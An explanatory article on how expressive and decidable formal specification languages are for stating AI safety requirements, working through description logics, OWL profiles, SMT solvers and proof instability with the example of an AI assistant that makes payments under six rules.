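# Expressiveness and decidability in languages for stating AI safety requirements

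## What do expressive, decidable and checkable mean for a safety requirement?

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with a mathematically defined meaning, so whether a system meets it is a mathematical question that a computer can sometimes answer. Engineers write such specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices, and some researchers want them for AI systems too. If the language is weak, a program can always determine whether the requirement holds. A stronger language lets people state more of what they care about, but there may be no program that gives an answer in every case.

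*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme for guaranteeing AI safety that combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier supplies a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Checking whether a specification is satisfied requires a system model, which is a mathematical description of the AI system and its surroundings together.

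### An assistant that makes payments

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant pay invoices and send messages, and imposes six requirements on it.

- (A) Nobody approves a payment that they requested.
- (B) Payments to one recipient never exceed a daily cap.
- (C) No payment precedes its approval, and every complaint eventually gets an answer.
- (D) Messages to outsiders do not depend on the payroll file.
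- (E) Any program the assistant writes or launches also obeys A to D.
- (F) The assistant causes no serious harm.

A to D look about equally simple in English, but they make quite different demands on a formal language. A needs relations between people and payments, B needs sums, and C needs a way to express order in time. No finite record can show a violation of C's second half, because however long a complaint has waited, an answer may still come. Specialists therefore do not count it as a "safety property", a term they reserve for properties whose every violation shows after finitely many steps. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in the broader sense usual in AI, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour.) D cannot be judged from one run of the system, because a message might contain an employee's salary by coincidence. Finding out whether the message depends on the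 payroll file requires comparing runs that differ only in that file. E concerns programs that nobody has written yet, and F depends on the meaning of "harm", which has disputed edge cases and no agreed definition.

A simple system model for the assistant would be a set of states, each recording the requests, approvals and running totals so far, with a rule for which state may follow which. The model could treat the staff as a source of arbitrary requests, since nobody can predict what they will ask for. Any proof about the assistant is a proof about this model, so if the company also has a payment card that the model leaves out, a proof of B does not cover it. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model affects confidence in the conclusion. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a specification is proved for those n steps, then confidence that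 the specification holds should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent.

### When one language can express more than another

*A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages* (Baader, 1990) gives an exact way to compare the expressiveness of languages, which people usually compare by intuition. The definition uses interpretations, which assign particular objects and relations to the symbols in a formula. An interpretation for requirement A supplies some people, some payments, a list of who requested which payments, and a list of who approved which payments. It satisfies A if no person appears with the same payment on both lists. On this view, the meaning of a specification is the collection of interpretations that satisfy it.

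Let Γ₁ and Γ₂ be sets of formulas in two languages. Γ₂ expresses Γ₁ if the symbols of Γ₁ can be translated into symbols of Γ₂ so that every interpretation satisfying Γ₁ agrees with one satisfying Γ₂, and every interpretation satisfying Γ₂ agrees with one satisfying Γ₁. The comparison ignores any auxiliary symbols in Γ₂. Baader points out that without the second condition, a formula that every interpretation satisfies would count as expressing almost anything. One language can express another if every set of formulas in the second has such a counterpart in the first. It is strictly more expressive if the second language cannot also express the first.

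Levesque and Brachman studied a small language, FL⁻, that illustrates inexpressibility. FL⁻ can describe a person who has a child, or a person whose children are all male, but not a person with at least one son and at least one daughter. For the payments assistant, FL⁻ could likewise require that a payment have an approval, or that all its approvals come from managers, but not that it have one approval from a manager and another from an auditor. A company restricted to FL⁻ would have to give up that last rule or replace it with a cruder one.

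### Five questions about one requirement

One might ask a computer at least five questions about a requirement written in a given language, and people loosely use "verification" for most of them.

Verification in the strict sense takes a system model and a specification and checks whether every possible run of the system meets the specification. The company wants to know this before it switches the assistant on.

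Consistency and implication are relations between requirements and involve no system. A, B and C are consistent if they can all hold together. An implication question is whether, for example, the company's own payment policy implies the regulator's. In a language with negation, either kind of question can be restated as the other, because P implies Q exactly when nothing satisfies both P and the negation of Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes checking whether a set of specifications is consistent as a standard source of logical satisfiability problems.

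A requirement is enforceable if a monitor that watches the system and can block its actions can prevent every violation. For B, the monitor keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would break the cap. For the complaints in C, there is no moment at which the monitor should step in. For D, a monitor that reads only the outgoing messages sees one run and has no other run to compare it with.

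Synthesis means using only the specification to build a system that meets it whatever the surroundings do. This requires more than a consistent specification. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant must make every requested payment the same day. The new rule is consistent with B, since both can hold when requests stay within the cap. But no assistant can guarantee both, because the staff may request more for one recipient than the cap allows.

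Certificate checking is the least demanding of the five. Someone supplies a proof, or an invariant (a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves), and the computer checks whether it establishes the claim, which is very different from having to discover it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a very large example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers had accepted the proof within about a day. Checking the proof could not settle whether the code proved the right statement, so the communities handled that question separately. Experts had already vetted a version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical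 library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was that same statement.

### Decidable, semi-decidable and neither

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers all of them correctly, each in finite time. Any single question is trivially decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

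The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gets every case right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* presents the argument as follows. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be numbered M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Suppose there were a program M_d that halts on the number n exactly when Mₙ, given its own number n, runs forever. If M_d is given its own number d, it halts exactly when it runs forever, which is impossible, so there is no such program. But anyone with a decision procedure for halting could build one by making it stop on the answer "no" and loop on the answer "yes", so there is no decision procedure either. An algorithm can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Questions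 are called semi-decidable when, as here, an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". Rice's theorem extends the undecidability to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

The halting problem is undecidable in general, but this does not put any particular program beyond understanding. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Whether it halts was an open question for three centuries, until Andrew Wiles's proof showed that it does not. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes a machine with 5,372 states whose halting would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof answers that instance too, though the general problem remains undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that compilers and model checkers (programs that explore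 the states of a system model) successfully analyse most of the code that people write.

Logical languages can be ranked by how much of this trouble they bring. Propositional logic ranks lowest, with only yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". For one payment and two employees, Ana and Ben, it needs four variables, one for each possible request and each possible approval. Requirement A becomes "not both Ana requested and Ana approved, and not both Ben requested and Ben approved". If we also require that somebody approved the payment and that Ana requested it, a program that tries all sixteen combinations finds one that works, with Ben approving. If Ben must also have requested it, as a joint request, no combination works. The same method handles any number of variables, so the satisfiability of propositional formulas, known as SAT, is decidable.

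First-order logic adds the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so that A can cover all people and all payments without listing them. A formula is valid if every interpretation satisfies it. For example, consider a policy under which only finance staff approve payments and nobody in finance requests any. The formula stating that this policy implies A is valid, and a prover would find its short proof at once. In 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that every valid first-order formula has a proof from fixed axioms and rules. A program can therefore go through all strings of symbols in order of length, test whether each is a proof, and record what it proves, and it will eventually list every valid formula. This method works only if the test always gives an answer. The encyclopedia article *Computability Theory* makes the general point that a referee must be able to check a proof step by step, so the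 set of acceptable proofs ought to be decidable. If a formula is not valid, the search for a proof may never end. Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no program can decide validity for every first-order formula, so first-order validity is semi-decidable but not decidable.

The truths of arithmetic are the true statements about whole numbers, addition and multiplication with unrestricted quantifiers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. They are not even semi-decidable, which means that no program can confirm every true statement and no false one. The output of such a program would be a computable list of axioms that yields exactly these truths, and Gödel proved in 1931 that no such list exists. A program can still check a certificate, in this case a proof from given axioms, but some truths will have no proof from those axioms.

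Restricting the quantifiers can restore decidability within arithmetic. The encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes bounded sentences, in which every quantifier has a numerical limit, such as "for every day up to day 365". These are decidable because each quantifier abbreviates a finite list of cases. Sentences that put an unlimited "there exists" in front of a bounded one are semi-decidable, because a procedure can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number works. Logicians use the term "fragment" for the part of a language that remains when some of its constructions are forbidden, and much of the practical work on specification languages is a search for fragments that are both decidable and useful.

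The same requirement can be decidable for one class of systems and undecidable for another, so the language it is written in does not by itself determine its decidability. Checking B, the daily cap, against a finished payment log only requires adding up the payments. For system models with finitely many states, B is decidable, since a program can visit every reachable state and check the totals. For arbitrary programs, B is undecidable. Given any program Q that makes no payments, we can build an assistant that runs Q and then pays one recipient more than the cap. This assistant violates B exactly when Q halts, so a method that could decide B for every program would solve the halting problem. A monitor through which all payments pass can still enforce B on any program, including this assistant, by refusing the payment that would exceed the cap. Requirement E is hard largely because it applies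 the modest demands of A to D to every program the assistant might write.

### Decidable does not mean fast

A decision procedure is of little use to the company if it takes longer than a human lifetime to run. Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how the time or memory they need in the worst case grows with the input length n. Four of these classes come up often in work on specification languages.

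- P (polynomial time): an algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³.
- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE (polynomial space): an algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME (exponential time): an algorithm solves the problem in 2 to the power of a polynomial in n steps.

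Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem there reduces to it, so it is one of the hardest in the class. SAT is NP-complete. A satisfying combination is easy to check but may be hard to find. Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If the two were equal, he writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, and the difference between finding certificates and checking them would largely disappear.

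Complexity classes describe worst cases, and the inputs that arise in practice can be easier. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case would take far too long on some inputs of size 100. Yet SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while failing on some quite small ones. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. Older accounts, which often say that SAT probably requires exponential time, are therefore out of date. The new algorithm, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reduces the exponent to the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows only a little more slowly than n. It gives no new results for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, and Fortnow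 expects that it will never beat the solvers already in use.

Computing time also depends on how compactly a language lets people write. Baader compares two small languages that have the same constructions and, by his definition, the same expressive power. In one, the author has to write out every definition in full, while in the other a definition may use terms defined elsewhere, as a company policy might define "authorised payment" using "approved invoice". Testing whether one concept falls under another takes time proportional to n² in the first language, where n is the length of the text. In the second, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. These results are consistent because writing out the definitions can make the text exponentially longer, which increases n. For some pairs of equally expressive languages, no algorithm can translate between them, and then one language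 may be decidable and the other not.

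## What did description logics give up to guarantee an answer?

Description logics are formal languages for defining kinds of things and deducing how the kinds relate. FL⁻, which is among the smallest, cannot express a company's requirement for one approval from a manager and another from an auditor. Researchers in artificial intelligence began building description logics around 1980 so that programs could store knowledge and draw conclusions from it. They wanted languages that were expressive enough for real applications but still let a program answer every question, and they soon learned that adding a single construction can remove that guarantee.

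### Concepts, roles and subsumption

A concept stands for a set of individuals, and a role stands for a relation between two individuals. In the payments example, Payment and Manager could be concepts, and approvedBy could be a role that links a payment to each person who approved it. FL⁻ builds larger concepts with AND, SOME and ALL. AND combines concepts, SOME requires a role to have at least one filler (an individual it links to), and ALL requires every filler of a role to belong to a given concept. So (AND Payment (SOME approvedBy) (ALL approvedBy Manager)) describes the payments that have an approver and whose approvers are all managers. Without the SOME condition, it would also cover payments with no approver, because ALL is satisfied when a role has no fillers.

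Concept D subsumes concept C if, under every interpretation, every instance of C is also an instance of D. Checking subsumption is the earlier implication question applied to definitions. The company's policy implies the regulator's if the regulator's concept of an allowed payment subsumes the company's.

Description logics keep facts about individuals, such as "Ana approved payment 17", in a separate part of the knowledge base. *The Description Logic Handbook* (Baader, McGuinness and colleagues) lists the open-world assumption among the features that set description logics apart from database languages. If the records show no approver for a payment, a database query reports that there is none, while a description logic system leaves open whether there is one.

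### One constructor too many

Brachman and Levesque, in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), gave a simple algorithm for subsumption in FL⁻. To test whether D subsumes C, it flattens nested ANDs, merges all the ALL conditions on the same role, and then looks in C for a match for each part of D. A named concept or a SOME condition matches only an identical one. An ALL condition in D matches an ALL condition in C on the same role if the description inside D's condition subsumes the one inside C's, which the algorithm checks by calling itself. The algorithm is sound and complete and runs in O(n²) time, where n is the length of the longer description.

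They then added one constructor, role restriction, and called the larger language FL. The expression (RESTR approvedBy Manager) narrows the role to approvers who are managers. The company can now write the rule it had to drop as (AND (SOME (RESTR approvedBy Manager)) (SOME (RESTR approvedBy Auditor))). FL still has no "or" and no "not", so the matching method might seem to need only small changes.

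A small example shows why it does not. Suppose a policy puts two conditions on each payment:

- Every approver who has a supervisor is trained: (ALL (RESTR approvedBy (SOME supervisor)) Trained).
- Every approver whose supervisors are all auditors is trained: (ALL (RESTR approvedBy (ALL supervisor Auditor)) Trained).

It follows that every approver is trained. If an approver has a supervisor, the condition about supervised approvers applies to her. If she has none, all her supervisors are trivially auditors, so the condition about auditors applies. Neither condition covers every approver, so an algorithm that looks for one matching part wrongly answers no. A correct algorithm has to consider both cases, and with n roles that a person may have or lack, there can be 2ⁿ combinations.

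The example adapts a proof by Diego Calvanese that Baader and colleagues reproduce. In the proof, having a filler for a role represents a propositional variable being false, and lacking one represents it being true. A formula holds under every combination of truth values exactly when a certain subsumption holds. Subsumption in FL is therefore at least as hard as showing that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Later work strengthened this result by showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

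Brachman and Levesque called this jump a "computational cliff". They also found that an extension's apparent size is a poor guide to how much harder it makes subsumption. Adding both "at least k fillers" and chains of roles to FL⁻ lets it describe a person with at least two grandchildren, yet subsumption stays tractable.

Levesque and Brachman (1985) offer a more general explanation in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. They argue that the power of a language lies largely in what it lets people leave unspecified. For example, a database row names the person who approved a payment, but a first-order sentence can state that Ana or Ben approved it without saying which. A program that reasons from that sentence may have to consider each possibility.

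### Comparing two paths

KL-ONE, the system from which most description logics descend, offered a more powerful constructor, the role-value map, which compares the individuals that two paths of roles lead to. With it, one can describe the people who know all their children's friends. The company could use it to require that every approver of a payment be a budget holder in the requester's department.

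In *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, Schmidt-Schauß (1988) proved that role-value maps make subsumption undecidable. His proof relies on the word problem for groups. The problem is to determine whether an equation between strings of letters follows from a given set of such equations, such as ab = ba, by replacing equals with equals. Novikov and Boone had proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can solve this problem for every group.

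The proof turns each letter into a role and each string into a path. The first concept describes an individual linked to a set of others that all satisfy the given equations. Extra role-value maps in this concept ensure that following any role from a member of the set leads back into the set, so the equations hold however long the path grows. The second concept requires the further equation to hold throughout the set. The second concept subsumes the first exactly when the further equation follows from the given ones, so a decision procedure for subsumption would also solve the word problem.

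Peter Patel-Schneider proved in *Undecidability of Subsumption in NIKL* (1989) that subsumption is also undecidable in KL-ONE's successor. According to Schmidt-Schauß, that proof uses more of the language, including inverse roles and limits on the number of fillers. People had been using such systems for years with classification algorithms that missed some subsumptions.

### Nobody approves a payment that they requested

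Requirement A also compares two paths from a payment, one to its requester and one to its approver. In its plain form, this comparison does not threaten decidability. It forbids the roles requestedBy and approvedBy from linking the same payment to the same person, which a first-order formula can state with only two variables, one for the payment and one for the person. Baader notes in *Description Logics* (2009) that the two-variable fragment of first-order logic is decidable.

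The difficulty starts with longer paths. Suppose the company strengthens A to require that the requester and approver come from different departments. Checking A now means comparing their departments, each of which is two steps from the payment.

Comparisons like this stay decidable if the roles are functional, meaning that each has at most one filler. Each payment would have one requester and one approver, and each person one department. A path then leads to at most one individual, so the comparison is between two individuals rather than two sets. Baader and colleagues report that subsumption is decidable when such comparisons are added to ALC, a standard description logic with "and", "or", "not" and both kinds of condition on roles. Hanschke (1992), in *Specifying Role Interaction in Concept Languages*, observes that the restricted form is still useful, although it lacks some of what people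 wanted from role-value maps. For the payments company, the restriction rules out joint requests and second approvals.

Here is how a program could use the restricted form to check a policy. Take the policy under which only finance staff approve payments and nobody in finance requests any. To find out whether it implies A, describe a payment that obeys the policy and breaks A:

(AND Payment (ALL approvedBy Finance) (ALL requestedBy (NOT Finance)) (SAME requestedBy approvedBy))

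Under the SAME condition, one person both requested and approved the payment. That person must be in finance as the approver and must not be in finance as the requester, so no such payment can exist, and the policy therefore implies A. The description has to be of a violation because the usual definition of the opposite condition, that requester and approver differ, requires both to exist. Under that definition, a payment still waiting for approval would count as non-compliant.

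Comparing chains of functional roles becomes undecidable again if the company adds general inclusion axioms, which are laws that apply to every individual, such as "the manager of anyone in finance is also in finance". An axiom can impose the same equation on every individual, which brings back the word problem.

All of this concerns what policies imply. A finished payment log is as easy to check for A as for B because the log is a database. Levesque and Brachman describe a database as leaving nothing unspecified, so inference reduces to calculation.

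### Incomplete answers, slow answers or a smaller language

*A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic* (Borgida and Patel-Schneider, 1994) sorts the reactions to these results into three groups. The builders of LOOM kept a rich language and accepted an algorithm that misses some conclusions. The builders of KRIS insisted on complete reasoning and accepted that it might sometimes take far too long. The builders of KANDOR, KRYPTON and, more or less, CLASSIC restricted the language until complete reasoning was fast.

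Designers can misjudge even a small language. People believed for years that KANDOR's algorithm was complete and ran in polynomial time, until Bernhard Nebel showed that it missed conclusions and that the problem it was meant to solve was NP-hard.

*Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991) draws on long experience with NIKL to argue against restricting the language. Users still need the content that a restricted language excludes, so they build their own mechanisms for it outside the system. Each application does this differently, and the slow reasoning that the restriction was meant to prevent returns in code that nobody has analysed. Alternatively, users enter a concept without a definition. For example, if the company cannot define "payment to a relative of the requester" in its language, it may add RelatedPartyPayment as a bare name. The system will then never recognise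 such a payment from the facts, and a person has to label each one. Doyle and Patil call these concepts "fake" primitives, and they argue that it makes little sense to optimise classification for a language in which many concepts cannot be classified.

They also reject the worst case as a standard. A construction that can require a lot of computation may add little when used sparingly, and a late or partial answer may still be useful. They would rather provide a fully expressive language, tolerate incomplete classification, and have the system weigh the computation an inference requires against its value.

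Levesque and Brachman had already replied to part of this. A robot that has to know whether it is raining before it acts cannot wait months for a theorem prover, as a mathematician can, and nobody had managed to describe an average case. A time limit guarantees an answer but makes it very hard to specify which answer. Borgida and Patel-Schneider make the same argument against incomplete reasoners, because developers who cannot tell which conclusions a system draws cannot build anything with known properties on top of it. Their own system, CLASSIC, partly avoids this problem. Named individuals had made its algorithm incomplete under the standard semantics, because a description such as "approved by Ana or Ben" reintroduces reasoning by cases. They therefore defined a slightly weaker semantics under which the algorithm is complete, and users can look up what it will not infer.

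For safety requirements, the harm from incomplete reasoning depends on what the reasoner fails to derive. If it misses that a policy implies A, the company gets a false alarm, which somebody investigates. If it misses a contradiction between two rules, the company may assume the rules are consistent. Doyle and Patil seem right that content excluded from a language turns up elsewhere, usually where it is harder to see. But their remedy suits a system that gives advice better than one that decides what to allow, and designers of policy languages for AI agents now face the same choice.

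### Fast in practice

The argument weakened somewhat during the 1990s, because complete reasoning in richer languages was faster than the theory suggested. The new programs used tableau algorithms, which Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991) brought to description logics. A tableau algorithm tests a subsumption by trying to build a counterexample. For the policy about trained approvers, it would start with a payment that has an untrained approver. It would then try giving the approver a supervisor, which contradicts one condition, and giving them none, which contradicts the other. When every attempt fails, there is no counterexample and the subsumption holds.

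In the worst case, the number of attempts grows exponentially, and so can the size of a single counterexample. Reasoning in ALC is PSPACE-complete without general inclusion axioms and EXPTIME-complete with them. Yet Baader reports that optimised systems such as KRIS, and later FaCT and RACE, behaved well in practice, even on some large knowledge bases. This is evidence about the definitions people tend to write, but it doesn't limit how long reasoning about a new definition could take.

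These reasoners made it possible to standardise quite expressive languages. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted the Web Ontology Language, OWL, for writing ontologies, which are shared vocabularies of concepts and roles with axioms about them. Checking consistency is EXPTIME-complete in the version called OWL Lite. In OWL DL it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, where a program may guess a solution and then take exponential time to check it. In OWL 2 DL, the richer successor from 2009, the bound is nondeterministic double exponential time, in which the exponent is itself exponential. To keep all three languages decidable, their designers gave up a good deal of expressiveness. OWL 2 DL can state requirement A, for instance, by declaring requestedBy and approvedBy disjoint. But it does not allow this for roles defined through chains, so the company cannot state the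 rule about departments in the same way.

OWL 2 also has three smaller profiles with polynomial-time reasoning. OWL 2 EL is based on the logic EL, which has AND and a form of SOME that can specify the kind of filler, but has no ALL, OR, or NOT. An EL description never leaves a choice open, so a program can build one minimal model and read the answers from it. Subsumption remains polynomial even with general inclusion axioms. With AND and ALL but no SOME, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete.

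EL suits medicine, where many definitions have the form "appendicitis is an inflammation located in the appendix". SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records with more than 300,000 concepts, relies on it. EL can also include a limited kind of path axiom, in which a chain of roles implies a single role. For example, if a disease is located in one organ and that organ is part of another, the disease is also located in the larger one. Reasoning remains polynomial with such axioms but becomes undecidable if chains are allowed on both sides of an axiom.

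EL would be too weak for the payments company. It cannot require all approvers to be managers, and OWL 2 EL cannot declare two roles disjoint, so it cannot state A directly. The other two profiles, OWL 2 QL (for querying large databases) and OWL 2 RL (for rule engines), do allow disjoint roles. Reasoning with A alone therefore takes little computation, but the rules a company might want to state alongside it can require more.

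### An ontology for AI risks

Some researchers have used these languages to describe AI systems and the law that applies to them. *AIRO* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) presents the AI Risk Ontology, based on the European Union's proposed AI Act and international risk management standards. One of the ontology's purposes is to help a company find out whether its system counts as "high-risk" under Annex III of the Act. The current specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, reduces this to five questions about the system: its domain of use, its purpose, its capability, who deploys it, and whom it affects. Certain combinations of answers make a system high-risk. In the 2022 version, one such combination was law enforcement authorities using AI to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation.

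A weak description logic works well for matching a description against a fixed list of combinations. Golpayegani and colleagues tried this on real cases from a public repository of AI incidents, and the ADAPT Centre's *Open Regtech Models and Tools* offers a public tool that helps people determine whether their system is high-risk. A person still has to decide what a system is for before the ontology can help. The specification also mentions an exception for systems whose output is purely accessory to a decision, but the provider has to demonstrate by argument that a system qualifies.

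AIRO also has concepts for risks, their sources, consequences and likelihood, the controls that reduce them, and the documents the Act requires. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) describes a wider set of tools built around AIRO, which rely on existing international standards because harmonised European ones did not yet exist. Because of the open-world assumption, an OWL reasoner will not report an error if a company has recorded no control for a risk, so finding such gaps requires a separate check that treats anything unrecorded as nonexistent.

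AIRO describes AI systems and does not state rules for their behaviour. The company could record that its assistant carries a risk of fraud, that the likelihood is low, and that separation of duties is the control. But AIRO has no concept of a payment and no role for its requester or approver, so requirement A would be missing from the record, and a reasoner could not use the record to tell whether the assistant obeys A.

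## Which requirements can SMT solvers decide?

The description logics behind OWL can count a payment's approvers but cannot add up amounts, so requirement B, the daily cap on payments to one recipient, needs a different kind of language. Engineers usually check such requirements with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make a formula true when symbols such as + and ≤ have their usual meanings. They write a formula that describes a violation of the requirement. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values give a concrete example of a violation. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the requirement holds in the system model.

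### The daily cap as a formula

Suppose a monitor allows a payment p only if total + p ≤ cap, where total is what the recipient has already received that day and all amounts are whole numbers of cents. The monitor also lets through corrections, which are payments of zero or less. If a single payment could break B, some values would satisfy this formula:

total ≤ cap and (total + p ≤ cap or p ≤ 0) and total + p > cap

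An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", with a separate solver for each theory, here arithmetic. The SAT solver treats every comparison as a yes-or-no variable. It has to make "total ≤ cap" true and "total + p ≤ cap" false, so it must make "p ≤ 0" true to satisfy the bracket. The arithmetic solver then tests whether any numbers fit this combination. None do, because adding total ≤ cap to p ≤ 0 gives total + p ≤ cap. The arithmetic solver returns a new clause that forbids the combination. No other combination is possible, so the formula is unsatisfiable and no payment breaks B.

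Now suppose the assistant handles two payments, p and q, at the same time and checks each against the old total. The conditions for a violation become total + p ≤ cap, total + q ≤ cap and total + p + q > cap. This time there is a solution, such as a cap of 1,000, a total of 0 and two payments of 600.

The basic design of an SMT solver is fairly small. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for program verification that has 13,612 lines of code and emits a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. The widely used solvers Z3 and cvc5 have about 519,000 and 358,000 lines, partly because they support many more theories and uses.

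### Where arithmetic stops being decidable

These formulas are linear, which means they add variables and multiply them only by constants. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that a program can decide whether any statement of linear arithmetic over the whole numbers is true, even with quantifiers. The worst case takes doubly exponential time with quantifiers, but satisfiability without them is NP-complete, like SAT. B stays linear if the company also pays in a second currency at a fixed rate of 1.1, since the new total satisfies 10·total′ = 10·total + 11·p.

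If the exchange rate r can vary, the formula contains the product r·p. A solver may handle one such product easily, but formulas can combine products into any polynomial. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so the satisfiability of such formulas is undecidable even without quantifiers. Whether B can be violated is still semi-decidable, which means that a search will eventually find a violation if one exists, but may run forever if there is none, as the company hopes.

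One common way around this is to let the variables range over all real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial arithmetic over the reals is decidable, also with quantifiers, although the standard method can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If no real numbers violate B, no whole numbers do either, but a violation in real numbers may be impossible in whole cents. The other common way is to use the fixed-size numbers that computers store. A 64-bit amount has finitely many values, so the solver can turn every bit into a propositional variable and pass the problem to the SAT solver. This makes the question decidable, but multiplication produces large formulas that can be very hard to solve.

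If late payments accrue continuous interest, the requirement needs the exponential function as well as polynomials. Tarski asked whether the arithmetic of the reals stays decidable with exponentials, and the question was still open when *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and Barrett, 2023) related it to neural networks. Adding sine makes the arithmetic undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can restrict real variables to whole numbers, and Matiyasevich's result applies again.

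Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that solvers can handle such functions if a small, stated error is acceptable. Their approach, which the solver dReal implements, requires a range for every variable and a tolerance δ greater than zero. dReal divides the ranges into boxes, computes bounds on each function over a box, and discards the boxes where some constraint cannot hold. It splits the remaining boxes until they are small enough. It reports either "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula as written has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula has a solution once every constraint is loosened by δ.

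The error does little harm when the formula describes a violation. With a cap of 10,000 and a δ of 0.01, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that the total with interest never exceeds the cap. An answer of "δ-satisfiable" may be a false alarm caused by a total of 9,999.995. If a system can reach the cap exactly but never exceed it, the solver can raise a false alarm however small δ is, so the method suits requirements that the system meets with some margin.

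### What quantifiers do

So far B has covered one recipient, but the company wants it to hold for every recipient, including future ones. The total therefore becomes a function of the recipient, and the invariant is now "for all r, total(r) ≤ cap". Suppose the assistant pays p to recipient a after checking that total(a) + p ≤ cap. A violation would require some recipient whose new total exceeds the cap, and the solver calls this unknown recipient s.

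The invariant has infinitely many instances, one for each possible r, and the solver has to choose which to use. Most verification tools attach a pattern to each quantifier to guide this choice. With the pattern total(r), the solver instantiates the invariant for any term that appears inside total( ). Since total(s) appears in the violation, the solver adds total(s) ≤ cap. The SAT solver then splits on whether s is a. If s is not a, the payment left total(s) unchanged, which contradicts the violation. If s is a, then total(s) = total(a), and the monitor's check rules out the violation. Shah and colleagues trace the same steps through a query about a program loop. That query is about 27 lines long in simplified form and 6,000 in full, because the verification tool adds its axioms about lists and other standard structures.

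Patterns are heuristics, so the instance that a proof needs may match none of them, or each new instance may contain a term that triggers another, without end. The solver then answers "unknown" or runs out of time. A better heuristic can help with particular formulas, but none works for every formula that mixes quantifiers, whole-number addition and arbitrary functions. Validity for these formulas is not even semi-decidable, because two quantified axioms, f(x, 0) = 0 and f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + x, define multiplication using only addition and a function symbol.

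### Proofs that break after harmless edits

Renaming a variable in the payment code does not change what the code does, but it may make the solver search in a different order and fail to find a proof of B that it found the day before. Engineers call this instability. It does not produce false proofs, but somebody has to investigate each failure.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common this instability is. They took 17,043 queries from six verification projects, all of which should be unsatisfiable. From each query they made 60 variants by reordering its assertions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. They ran Z3 on each variant for up to 60 seconds. They called a query stable if Z3 solved at least 95 per cent of its variants, unsolvable if it solved fewer than 5 per cent, and unstable if the result fell in between or the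 three methods disagreed. They used statistical tests to account for the small samples. The study ran more than three million queries and took about 578 days of processor time.

With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6 per cent of the queries were unstable. In the worst project, a security hypervisor called Komodo, 5.0 per cent were unstable, or about a hundred queries. Developers probably face more instability than this, because the projects were finished and their developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds made little difference. Upgrading Z3 sometimes introduced instability, and 285 queries that were stable in one version had become unstable in a later one. Zhou and colleagues traced two-thirds of them to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or".

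Komodo also provides some evidence about decidability. Another team had reimplemented part of it in a decidable fragment, with a fixed bound on every loop. In that version, 0.52 per cent of queries were unstable, compared with 4.27 per cent for roughly the same features in the original. The two versions differ in features and in what they prove, so the choice of language may not explain the whole gap.

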